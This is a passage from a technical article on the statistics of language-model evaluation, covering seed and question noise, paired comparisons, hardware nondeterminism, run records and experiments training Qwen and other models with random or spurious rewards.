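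The first step of the procedure also applies to training recipes. Before comparing a new method with SFT, a group can run its SFT code on a public dataset and check that it reproduces a published result. Hugging Face's reasoning traces suit this check because the model trained on them and its scores are public. The group should then give the old recipe as many trial runs, with different learning rates and training lengths, as it gave its own method. Few papers do this, partly because tuning a rival's method uses computing time that the group could spend improving its own.

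## Telling a real difference from noise, and recording what was run

Two tests of the same model will usually give different scores, even after researchers fix the prompt, the sampling settings and the scoring program. This variation has four sources, and measuring each one requires repeating the test in a different way.

| Source | What varies | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The random choice of tokens in each answer | Run the same test with a new sampling seed, the number that starts the random generator |
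| Questions | Which problems the benchmark happens to contain | Estimate it with a formula, because repeating the same benchmark cannot reveal it |
| Training | The order of the training data and the initial values of any new weights | Train again with a new training seed |
| Machine | Hardware, numerical precision and software | Run the same test on a different set-up |

Most papers that give error bars cover only one of these. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

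### Sampling seeds

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine reasoning models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, 20 times each on three benchmarks, changing only the sampling seed between runs. On AIME 2024, the same model's scores differed by up to 15 points. On AMC 2023, another competition set, which has 40 problems, they differed by up to 13 points.

The reported 5 to 15 points must be the range between the best and worst runs, although the paper calls it a standard deviation. The standard deviation of a score on 30 independently sampled questions cannot exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. In 20 runs, the best and worst scores are typically 3.7 standard deviations apart, so a 15-point range corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4 points.

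Averaging over several runs reduces the noise. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of ten has a standard error of 5/√10, or about 1.6 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for benchmarks as small as AIME. DeepSeek had used 64 for its distilled models, but the AIME 2024 scores reported for LIMO and Oat-Zero each came from a single run.

#### Two worked comparisons

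DeepScaleR and Open-RS3 are both products of reinforcement learning on DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested all three with ten seeds. The standard error of the difference between two averages is

SE = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where s is the standard deviation between runs and n the number of runs. For DeepScaleR this gives √(6.6²/10 + 4.8²/10), or 2.6 points.

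| AIME 2024 | Starting model | DeepScaleR | Open-RS3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of ten runs | 28.7 | 37.0 | 29.7 |
| Standard deviation between runs | 4.8 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Lead over the starting model | | 8.3 | 1.0 |
| Standard error of the lead | | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 95% interval (lead ± 1.96 standard errors) | | 3.2 to 13.4 | −3.1 to 5.1 |

DeepScaleR's lead is more than three standard errors, so sampling luck is unlikely to explain it. Open-RS3's lead is half a standard error, which could mean no gain from training or a true gain of four or five points, but is hard to reconcile with the 10 to 15 points its developers reported.

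### The choice of questions

Those intervals describe how much the score would vary if somebody repeated the test on the same 30 problems. They leave out the variation that comes from using those 30 problems rather than another 30 of the same kind. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that the spread between seeds cannot include this variation, however many seeds there are. A researcher may ignore it only if she is interested in the 2024 AIME problems themselves, and few researchers are.

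Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula. When each answer is right or wrong and the model answers each of N questions once, a score of p has a standard error of

SE = √(p(1 − p)/N)

For the starting model on AIME 2024, the binomial standard error is √(0.287 × 0.713/30), or 8.3 points. It combines variation between seeds with variation from the choice of questions. These variances add, so subtracting the variance between seeds leaves √(8.26² − 4.8²), or about 6.7 points, from the choice of questions. The same calculation gives 5.8 points for DeepScaleR. Running more seeds will not reduce either question-related error.

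A common mistake is to treat the ten runs as 300 separate questions. The formula then gives a standard error of 2.6 points for the starting model instead of about 6.9, because it treats repeated answers to the same question as independent. Benchmarks that contain related questions cause the same problem. MGSM has 250 grade-school problems translated into several languages, for 2,500 questions in all. Miller found a standard error of 0.86 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.62 when he grouped the translations of each problem. For DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one that assumed independence.

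#### Comparing question by question

Two models tested on the same questions share much of the chance variation in their scores. If the 2024 problems were unusually easy, they were probably easy for both. A paired comparison uses this by taking the difference between the two models' scores on each question and computing the standard error of those differences.

Suppose two models each answer the 500 problems of MATH-500 once. Both solve 300, only the old model solves 20, only the new one solves 45, and neither solves the other 135. The scores are 64% and 69%. If we treat the two scores as independent, the difference of 5 points has a standard error of 3.0 points and could easily be luck. But both models answered the same questions, so we can subtract the old model's result from the new one's on each question. The difference is +1 or −1 on 65 questions and zero on the rest, so its variance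 is 65/500 − 0.05², or 0.1275. The standard error is then √(0.1275/500), or 1.6 points, and the gain is about three standard errors. This paired comparison needs no extra model runs, only a record of which questions each model got right.

How much it helps depends on how closely the models agree about which questions are hard. If q₁ and q₂ are the standard errors from the choice of questions and ρ is the correlation between the models' success rates across questions, then

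SE² = q₁² + q₂² − 2ρq₁q₂ + (sampling part)²

The published averages don't include ρ, but the formula shows how much rests on it in DeepScaleR's case.

| Correlation ρ | Standard error of the 8.3-point lead | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no pairing) | 9.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 6.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 3.9 | 2.1 |

The two models' scores are probably highly correlated, since one model is a further-trained copy of the other. Even so, AIME 2024 alone is borderline evidence that DeepScaleR is better at problems of this kind. Adding AIME 2025, where DeepScaleR led by 8.0 points, strengthens the evidence. Across the 60 questions in both exams, assuming a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls to about 3.4 points and the combined lead is 2.4 standard errors. Hochlehnert and colleagues released all the outputs, so anyone can compute the true correlation.

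#### Pairing and averaging together

Pairing removes noise from shared difficulty and averaging removes noise from sampling, so a study needs both to remove both kinds. In Wang's figures for a model that solves about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, the standard error of a difference is 6 points with neither method, 4 with either one, and 1 to 2 with both. Using both lowers the smallest difference a study can detect from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

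Wang measured these quantities for more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found a rule of thumb that readers can apply with only the published scores. If each model answered each question once, the paired standard error of the difference is roughly √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the accuracy and N is the number of questions. This is the same as the standard error of a single score. At 64% on MATH-500 it is 2.1 points, so a gain of less than about 4 points could be chance. At 30% on AIME it is 8.4 points, which raises that threshold to about 16.

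On MATH-500, the choice of questions typically contributes less than half as much noise as the sampling of answers, so averaging several answers per question can cut the standard error to under 1 point. Averaging helps less on AIME because it has so few questions, and adding questions from other years or competitions works better.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce sampling noise. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature zero it always picks the likelier answer, so its chance of being right on each question becomes either 0 or 1. This removes the sampling noise but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and averaging repeated answers to the same question can't reduce that variance.

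#### More than two models

A table of results usually compares many models. Six models make 15 pairs, and if each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is up to about a half. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) fits one statistical model to all the scores, accounting for pairing and correcting for the number of comparisons, and applies it to six open-weight models on 1,497 shared questions. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that computes paired and clustered error bars, so researchers don't have to program the formulas themselves.

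Researchers can catch many mistakes in such calculations by running the same model twice with different seeds and analysing the two runs as though they came from different models. If the difference is often significant, the error bars are too small.

### Training seeds

These comparisons test whether one set of weights is better than another. Claims about a training method need evidence from several training runs, because retraining the same model with a new seed gives different weights. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested developers' released checkpoints, so they had one training run per method.

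Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. After several weeks of comparing datasets, they repeated one training run with three seeds, which changed only the order of the data and the initial values of the small correction they were training. The scores on 1,000 questions were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any dataset or recipe they had tried, so they withdrew five conclusions.

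They also give the number of training runs per method needed to detect a true difference Δ with 90% probability, when σ is the standard deviation between runs:

n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ)²

When σ is 4.4 points, detecting a 6.3-point effect takes 11 runs of each method, and detecting a 3.2-point effect takes 40. The formula also works for sampling seeds. When σ is 5 points, detecting a 3-point difference on the fixed AIME problems takes 59 runs of each model.

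Three runs give only a rough estimate of σ, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos put its 95% interval at 2.3 to 27.7 points. Formatting also caused part of the drop in the bad run, since 41% of its answers lacked the final line that the scoring program looks for, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. Their result is a good reason to repeat a training run, but it doesn't provide a value of σ that other studies can use.

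Pretraining seems to be steadier. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial weights. The standard deviation of their scores was 0.2 points on HellaSwag (a large sentence-completion test), 1.1 on HumanEval and 0.4 on GSM8K. The models solved only 4% of the GSM8K problems, so the GSM8K figure can't be used to estimate the variation among models that solve 80%.

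A group that can do only a few training runs should use its first repeat run for the baseline method. If two runs of the baseline differ by as much as the new method's gain, it is too early to write up the gain.

### What the re-evaluation found

Hochlehnert and colleagues used their standard set-up to retest models from about a dozen papers. The results depended on the starting model. Reinforcement learning on DeepSeek's distilled models helped little. The Open-RS models, STILL-3 and Light-R1 did not improve significantly, II-Thought and FastCuRL improved modestly, and only DeepScaleR improved consistently. Reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5 base models gave significant gains, most clearly on the larger benchmarks, but the trained models usually still scored below Alibaba's own instruct versions. The main exception was Open Reasoner Zero, which beat the instruct version on five of the six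 benchmarks. SFT on reasoning written by stronger models improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on nearly every benchmark.

They then compared AIME 2024 with AIME 2025 and concluded that reinforcement learning overfits to familiar benchmarks and SFT generalises better. Nearly all the models, including the untrained ones, scored lower on AIME 2025, so the raw drop is a poor measure of overfitting. The table instead shows each model's gain over its reference model on both tests.

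| Model | Reference model | Gain, AIME 2024 | Gain, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reinforcement learning* | | | |
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| FastCuRL | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 7.6 | 4.7 |
| STILL-3 | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10.0 | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 16.4 | 15.7 |
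| *SFT* | | | |
| s1.1 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.7 | 13.7 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8.0 | 10.7 |
| OpenThinker | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 18.2 | 18.7 |

LIMR and Oat-Zero lost their whole gain on the newer problems, but DeepScaleR and Open Reasoner Zero kept theirs. Sampling luck does not explain the losses, since the standard error across seeds is about 1.6 points for each of LIMR's two scores. The losses are clearest for models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That base model fell from 20.7% to 8.7% without any reinforcement learning, possibly because its pretraining data contained the older problems. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model, which was trained with supervised fine-tuning, also fell, from 52.3% to 39.0%.

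The table therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Hochlehnert and colleagues drew. Some of the AIME 2024 gains from reinforcement learning did not carry over to new problems, while the SFT gains in this sample did. The two groups also differ in their starting models and in whether they had a stronger teacher, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method. Results from the two years also can't be paired by question, because the questions are different.

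### Why identical weights give different text

At temperature zero, the same weights and prompt ought to give the same text every time. In practice they often don't.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because 0.1 is too small to change 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model adds thousands of numbers at each step, and a different order changes the probabilities slightly. Usually this doesn't affect the text, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the text may then differ.

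*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows one such case. On one set-up, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and the two answers diverged.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the order of addition changes with the batch size, the number of requests that the software processes together. The software splits its sums differently for small and large batches, so an answer can depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. A common theory, which Yuan and colleagues also give, is that the order changes because a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable sequence. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the operations a model needs to produce text do not depend on which core finishes first, and that multiplying the same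 matrices a thousand times gives exactly the same result each time.

The remedy is to use operations that add in the same order for any batch size. A forum summary with the same title, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different texts with the standard software and one with the modified software. In a separate speed test, the modified software took 42 seconds and the standard software 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the same approach into SGLang, a widely used program for running models.

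#### How much the machine changes a score

Yuan and colleagues tested four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They ran each set-up in three number formats. BF16, the usual one, keeps 7 bits for the digits of a number, FP16 keeps 10, and FP32 keeps 23. The table shows the standard deviation of the score across the 12 set-ups, in points.

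| Model and test | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |

Reasoning models are affected more because their long answers leave more chances for a near-tie. On MATH-500, over 90% of the distilled model's answers differed at some point between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

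So a single run at temperature zero is no more reliable than a sampled one. For this model on AIME 2024 it may be less reliable, since Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 6.3 points between sampled runs. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several runs, or using FP32 for a single run at temperature zero. FP32 doubles the memory and time. Their program stores the weights in 16 bits but computes in FP32, which takes 34% less memory than full FP32 and is nearly as stable.

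Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters and, even after averaging over several seeds, found differences of up to 8 points on AIME 2024 for an Open-RS model and 6 for the 7-billion-parameter distilled model. Some of that is sampling noise. If each cluster's score is an average of ten runs, the best and worst of five identical clusters would typically differ by about 4 points, and 8 was the largest difference they saw.

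The sampled runs by Yuan and colleagues suggest that the machine adds little variation beyond that from sampling. They tested the distilled model on six set-ups in BF16 with 64 answers per AIME problem, and the averages had a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Sampling alone should give about 6.3/√64, or 0.8. With 16 answers per problem, the observed figure was 1.7 and the expected one 1.6. Rounding differences seem to act like another random seed, so they average out with the rest of the sampling noise.

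Unlike random noise, evaluation software can shift scores in the same direction every time, because it can change the prompt or the scoring. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared two programs, LightEval and Evalchemy, on AIME 2024 with three seeds. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 26.6% with both, while s1.1-7B scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. They describe such differences as generally 1 to 2 points, but the gap for s1.1-7B was 4.5 points. With three seeds, that gap is less than two standard errors and may be chance.

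#### Models on other people's machines

Many groups can use the largest open-weight models only through a hosting company. This solves the versioning problem only if the company runs the published weights unchanged. Michaelov and colleagues count it as a solution because the weights are public and fixed, but the company may have quantised them. It also chooses the chat template, the token limit, the default sampling settings and the batch size.

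Of these, only the batch size produces random variation that averaging removes. A quantised copy is a slightly different model, so more runs give a more precise score for the copy, not for the original. A low token limit or a wrong template lowers the score in every run.

A researcher can check for this with a few dozen prompts. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites a method that compares a company's outputs with known reference outputs to detect whether it has switched to a cheaper or less precise version of a model. The paper studies the probabilities of individual tokens, which can reveal small numerical differences before they change the text. If the host returns token probabilities, the researcher can compare them with those from her own BF16 copy on the same text. If the model is too big for her to run, she can compare two hosts with each other or with the developer's own service. Agreement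 between two hosts is weaker evidence, since both may have made the same change.

For a before-and-after study, it is best to run the original model and the trained version on the same setup. If a company hosts the original and the researcher runs the trained version herself, the measured gain includes the effect of every difference between the two setups.

### A record of one run

Michaelov and colleagues propose a checklist for papers that make general claims about a language model. For an open-weight model, the minimum is a link to the exact weights and the date of download. They add quantisation, hardware and software versions in the body of the paper. The checklist does not mention sampling seeds or the chat template. Hochlehnert and colleagues ask for runs with several seeds and for the code, prompts and outputs.

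The record below combines the two sets of advice for the starting model in the worked examples. Entries in plain type come from the re-evaluation, and those in italics are invented to complete the example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Weights | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, from DeepSeek's page on Hugging Face, *revision 0123abc (all 40 characters in the file)* |
| Downloaded | *3 March 2025, copy kept on the group's server* |
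| Precision | *BF16, no quantisation* |
| Training by this group | None |
| Test | AIME 2024, 30 questions, *dataset revision 4567def* |
| Chat template | The model's own, *from the tokenizer file of the same revision* |
| Prompt | *A request to put the final answer in a box, then the problem; no worked examples* |
| Sampling | *Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95* |
| Token limit | 32,768 |
| Seeds | Ten, *numbered 0 to 9* |
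| Software | LightEval 0.8.1 with *vLLM 0.8.2*, in a published Docker image |
| Hardware | One A100 PCIe GPU, 8 virtual processors, 128 GB of memory, rented from Runpod |
| Batch size | *At most 64 requests at once* |
| Scoring | LightEval's extractor for LaTeX answers |
| Result | Mean 28.7%, standard deviation between runs 4.8 |
| Outputs | *One file with 300 rows: question, seed, full text, extracted answer, right or wrong, number of tokens, whether the answer reached the limit* |

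The revision matters because a developer can change a model's files, including the chat template, without changing its name. The Docker image, a packaged copy of the software, preserves the versions of smaller libraries that people rarely think to list. If the group trained the model itself, the record also needs the training code, the training seed and the number of training runs, including discarded runs.

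Researchers who can publish only one thing besides the score should publish the file of outputs. Another group can use it to pair its own model's outputs with the published ones question by question and to recompute the error bars, neither of which is possible with only a mean and a standard deviation.

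## Training results that hold for one model family only

A training gain can be far larger than the noise and still appear only on the model the researchers happened to choose. In the best-known demonstration, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points. Llama and OLMo models barely improved with such rewards, and some got worse.

### The random-reward experiment

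Shao and colleagues trained ten models with GRPO, the method that compares several answers to the same problem. Four belonged to the Qwen2.5 family (two mathematics models and two general ones), four were Llama 3 models and two were versions of OLMo 2 7B. Each run took 300 steps. At every step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 64 problems, and each answer earned a reward of 1 or 0. Only the rule for the reward changed:

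- Correct: the answer matches the answer key.
- Majority vote: it matches the untrained model's most common answer among 64 attempts.
- Format: it contains a box with something in it.
- Incorrect: it matches a majority answer that is wrong. This run used only the problems where the majority was wrong.
- Random: a coin toss decides.

They also tried correct rewards with a single training problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH-500 and gained from all of these.

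| Reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 |
| Correct, one training problem | 26.0 |
| Incorrect | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Format | 13.8 |

The gains for correct and random rewards are unchanged in the latest version, which appeared at ICML in 2026. The other gains are from the June 2025 version, and some differ from the earlier figures that Chandak and colleagues quoted. In June 2025, Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work, but in their revised abstract they attribute the effect to a bias in GRPO.

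The starting score is disputed, as described above. Shao and colleagues measured it with Alibaba's default system prompt, which probably lowered the score and made all the gains look larger.

Outside the Qwen family, OLMo 2 7B started at 9.0% and gained 15.5 points from correct rewards, but no other reward helped it much. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 36.8% and gained about seven points from correct rewards and nothing from random ones. The effect also varied within the Qwen family. The smaller mathematics model needed more than 100 steps before random rewards helped, and the two general models improved clearly with every reward except the random one.

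The results also depended on the test. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points from correct rewards and 10.2 from random ones. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the effect mainly to memorised test questions, an explanation that the next section examines.

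### Why random rewards should do nothing

The advantage of answer i is its reward after GRPO's normalisation within a group of G answers:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Training then changes the weights to increase

J = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ Σₜ min( ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ ) ]

Here ρᵢₜ is the probability the updated model gives token t of answer i, divided by the token's probability when the model wrote the answer. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Shao and colleagues set ε to 0.2, so the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. Many versions of GRPO also subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model, but Shao and colleagues left it out.

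Now suppose that a coin decides every reward. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, and no answer has a better chance of a reward than any other, so the expected advantage of each answer is zero. Without clipping, the update for an answer is its advantage times a direction that depends only on the text. Since the coin knows nothing about the text, the expected update is

E[A × direction] = E[A] × E[direction] = 0

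A single update still moves the weights, but in a random direction, and over many updates there should be no systematic change.

Most of the model's answers are correct, so random rewards and random penalties both fall mostly on correct answers. The two effects cancel, so the model's accuracy does not explain why random rewards help.

### How clipping could favour habits

The cancellation fails once clipping takes effect. Training uses each batch of 1,024 answers for eight successive updates. After the first update, the model differs slightly from the one that generated the answers, so the ratio ρ starts to move away from 1. When ρ is outside the limits, clipping removes half of the signal.

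| Ratio ρ for a token | Effect of a positive advantage | Effect of a negative advantage | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Raises the probability | None | Raises it |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Raises it | Lowers it | None |
| Above 1.2 | None | Lowers it | Lowers it |

On average, then, training pulls a token back whenever its probability has changed too much. This affects tokens unequally because the limits are proportional to each token's earlier probability. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to cross the upper limit, which is impossible, so this effect can raise its probability again after a fall but never lower it after a rise. A token with a probability of 0.02 crosses the upper limit at 0.024, so it can be pulled back down after a small rise. Shao and colleagues argue that over many steps this concentrates probability on what the model already does often.

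They tested the idea by removing clipping in three ways. With clipping, the average probability of the model's tokens rose during training, and so did the model's score. Without it, the average probability stayed roughly constant and the score did not improve reliably. However, when they deleted the clipping from the code, results varied a lot with the random seed, and some runs reached high scores.

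They also varied the chance of a reward. The model eventually gained 15 to 20 points at 70%, 30% and 0.1%, but its score did not change at zero. At 0.1%, only about one problem in each batch of 64 has any rewarded answer. Dividing by the standard deviation turns that single reward into an advantage of about 3.9, so the model still changes enough for clipping to have an effect.

### Code reasoning

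Training that strengthens a model's existing habit helps only if the habit is a good one. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers and made up the code's output. Training with spurious rewards raised this share to over 90%, usually within 15 steps, though with random rewards it rose more slowly, to 95.6%.

The table shows how often four models used code before training, and how often they were right with code and without it. The last column shows the change in score when Shao and colleagues forced every answer to begin with a sentence announcing a solution in Python.

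| Model | Answers with code | Correct with code | Correct without | Change when forced to use code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 |

The June 2025 version gives two different figures for the first model's accuracy without code, 28.0% and 35.0%. Only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%.

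Using code helped the two mathematics models but hurt the other two. Nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B's gain came from problems where it stopped using code. The other Llama and OLMo models used little or no code, so training had no code use to strengthen.

More frequent use of code explains only part of the gain. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B had kept its old accuracy with and without code, using code in 95.6% of answers would have raised its score by ten points, to about 59.5%. Random rewards raised it by twice as much. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only answers without Python, the gain from the format reward disappeared, but the gain on MATH-500 from rewarding incorrect answers did not. They suggest that training also reduced repetition, which would fit the low starting score.

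### The dispute over clipping

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to test training algorithms. RLoo and REBEL, which follow the expected update more closely than GRPO does, left the score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model unchanged. GRPO raised the score with one random seed and lowered it with another. On a problem without a language model, a choice between two equally good options, GRPO drifted towards whichever option was more likely at the start. These results support the idea that GRPO favours outputs that are already likely, but they also suggest that a gain from random rewards is partly luck.

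In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (December 2025), Chen, Li and colleagues argued that clipping isn't the cause of the improvement from random rewards. They repeated the random-reward training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same settings and found that clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. The model improved in several runs without clipping and got worse in some runs with it.

They agree with Shao and colleagues that clipping concentrates probability. In their runs, the model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible answers, fell with clipping and rose without it. But the score could improve either way, so they conclude that clipping keeps training stable and that the model doesn't learn anything useful from it.

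| | Shao and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without clipping | No reliable gain, but large variation between seeds | Often a gain |
| Role of clipping | Favours existing habits, which can raise the score | Makes the model more certain, which may help or hurt |
| Who benefits | Models whose common habits lead to correct answers | Models that already solve most of the training problems |
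| Llama | Base and instruct versions do not benefit | A distilled version does |

Both groups saw some runs improve without clipping, so their experiments conflict less than their conclusions do. Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument, which is weaker. They calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping, but this comparison ignores direction. With random rewards, the ordinary part averages out, so the part due to clipping can outgrow it over the 2,400 updates in a run if it keeps the same direction.

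Chen and colleagues base their explanation on the number of correct answers, n, in a group of G answers. A correct reward would give the correct answers a total advantage of n(G − n)/G, before dividing by the standard deviation. Random rewards give them zero on average, and Chen and colleagues call the difference damage. In a group of 16, the damage is 4 if half the answers are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. This helps explain why the scores of strong models fluctuate less, but not why they would rise. The formula also gives 1.75 when only two answers are correct.

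The most useful new evidence comes from training other models with random rewards. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved both with and without clipping. Without clipping, it rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before training collapsed at around step 150. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B hardly improved when trained on past AIME questions. Random rewards therefore do not always improve Qwen models, and they can improve a model built from Llama. However, the Llama-based model had learned from DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning, and Chen and colleagues limited answers to 8,192 tokens in training, so part of its gain may come from finishing answers within that limit.

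### How well the model already does the task

Wu, Wang and colleagues proposed in *Mirage or Method?* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026) that the family matters less than the match between model and task, which they measured by pass@k. On their account, almost any training will bring out an ability if the model can already solve that type of problem in some of its attempts, but only correct rewards will help a model that can't.

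Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit. The tests covered mathematics and several kinds of logic puzzle. Qwen had high pass@k in mathematics and Llama did not. Both had high pass@k on the Operation and Counterfactual parts of KOR-Bench, a reasoning test that relies little on prior knowledge. Both had low pass@k on its other three parts and on SynLogic, a collection of synthetic puzzles. The table shows some of the changes in points.

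| Reward | Qwen, MATH-500 | Qwen, Operation | Qwen, SynLogic | Llama, MATH-500 | Llama, Operation | Llama, SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score (%) | 40.8 | 27.2 | 1.5 | 32.5 | 60.4 | 0.8 |
| Correct | +30.2 | +55.2 | +41.1 | +6.1 | +15.6 | +20.2 |
| Majority vote | +28.6 | +29.2 | +1.3 | +5.2 | +6.8 | +0.7 |
| Random | +16.7 | +26.4 | +8.7 | −5.7 | +8.8 | −0.8 |
| Incorrect | +16.2 | +33.6 | −1.5 | −6.1 | +9.6 | 0.0 |
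| Format | +14.5 | +10.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | +8.4 | 0.0 |

The only finding that held everywhere was that correct rewards improve the score. Random and incorrect rewards helped Llama on Operation, so their success is not unique to Qwen, but they mostly failed for both models on SynLogic. Training that only penalises wrong answers followed the same pattern, bringing Qwen to 68.7% on MATH-500, close to the 71.0% from full training, but leaving it at 1.5% on SynLogic.

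Some results fit the hypothesis badly. Llama on MATH-500 counts as a weak match, yet majority voting raised its score almost as much as correct rewards did. Counterfactual counts as a strong match for both models, but incorrect rewards lowered both models' scores on it. Qwen also gained 8.7 points on SynLogic from random rewards.

The two models are also hard to compare because Qwen2.5-7B is a base model and had more to gain from learning to present its answers than the Llama model, which is an instruct model. Qwen's starting score of 40.8% on MATH-500 is also well below the 64.6% that Zeng and colleagues report, and the 57.5% it reached with random rewards is still below that figure.

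This also affects what pass@k means. A model that can solve a problem but often fails to state its answer has a low score and a high pass@k. If it succeeds in 27% of independent attempts at each problem, its pass@8 is 92%. A high pass@k may therefore partly reflect formatting failures that a little training can fix. This makes it more useful as a warning that a little training could raise the score, whatever the reason.

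### One training example

*One Training Example* reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem from a set of 1,209 raised its MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same gain as training on the full set.

The best-studied problem asks for the wind speed that exerts a certain pressure on a sail. The last step is to take the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, though the answer key has 12.8. Before training, the model could usually do everything up to that step, and 58% of its attempts ended in 12.7. It soon learned to solve the problem nearly every time, but its score on other problems kept rising for more than a thousand training steps. Eventually its reasoning about the sail turned into multilingual gibberish, while its answers to test problems stayed normal.

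Changing the answer key shows how little of this depended on the reward. The scores are from the best checkpoint on the test.

| Training signal | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| The sail problem, with 12.8 as the answer | 74.8% |
| The same, with 12.7 | 73.4% |
| The same, with 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gave | 57.0% |
| The same, with 929,725, which it never gave | 64.4% |
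| No reward, only a bonus for higher entropy | 63.4% |

The entropy bonus makes the model less certain and doesn't teach it any mathematics, yet it accounts for more than 27 points of the 39-point gain. Chen and colleagues saw gains both when entropy rose and when it fell. When opposite changes both raise a score, the most likely explanation is that the starting model was performing below its ability.

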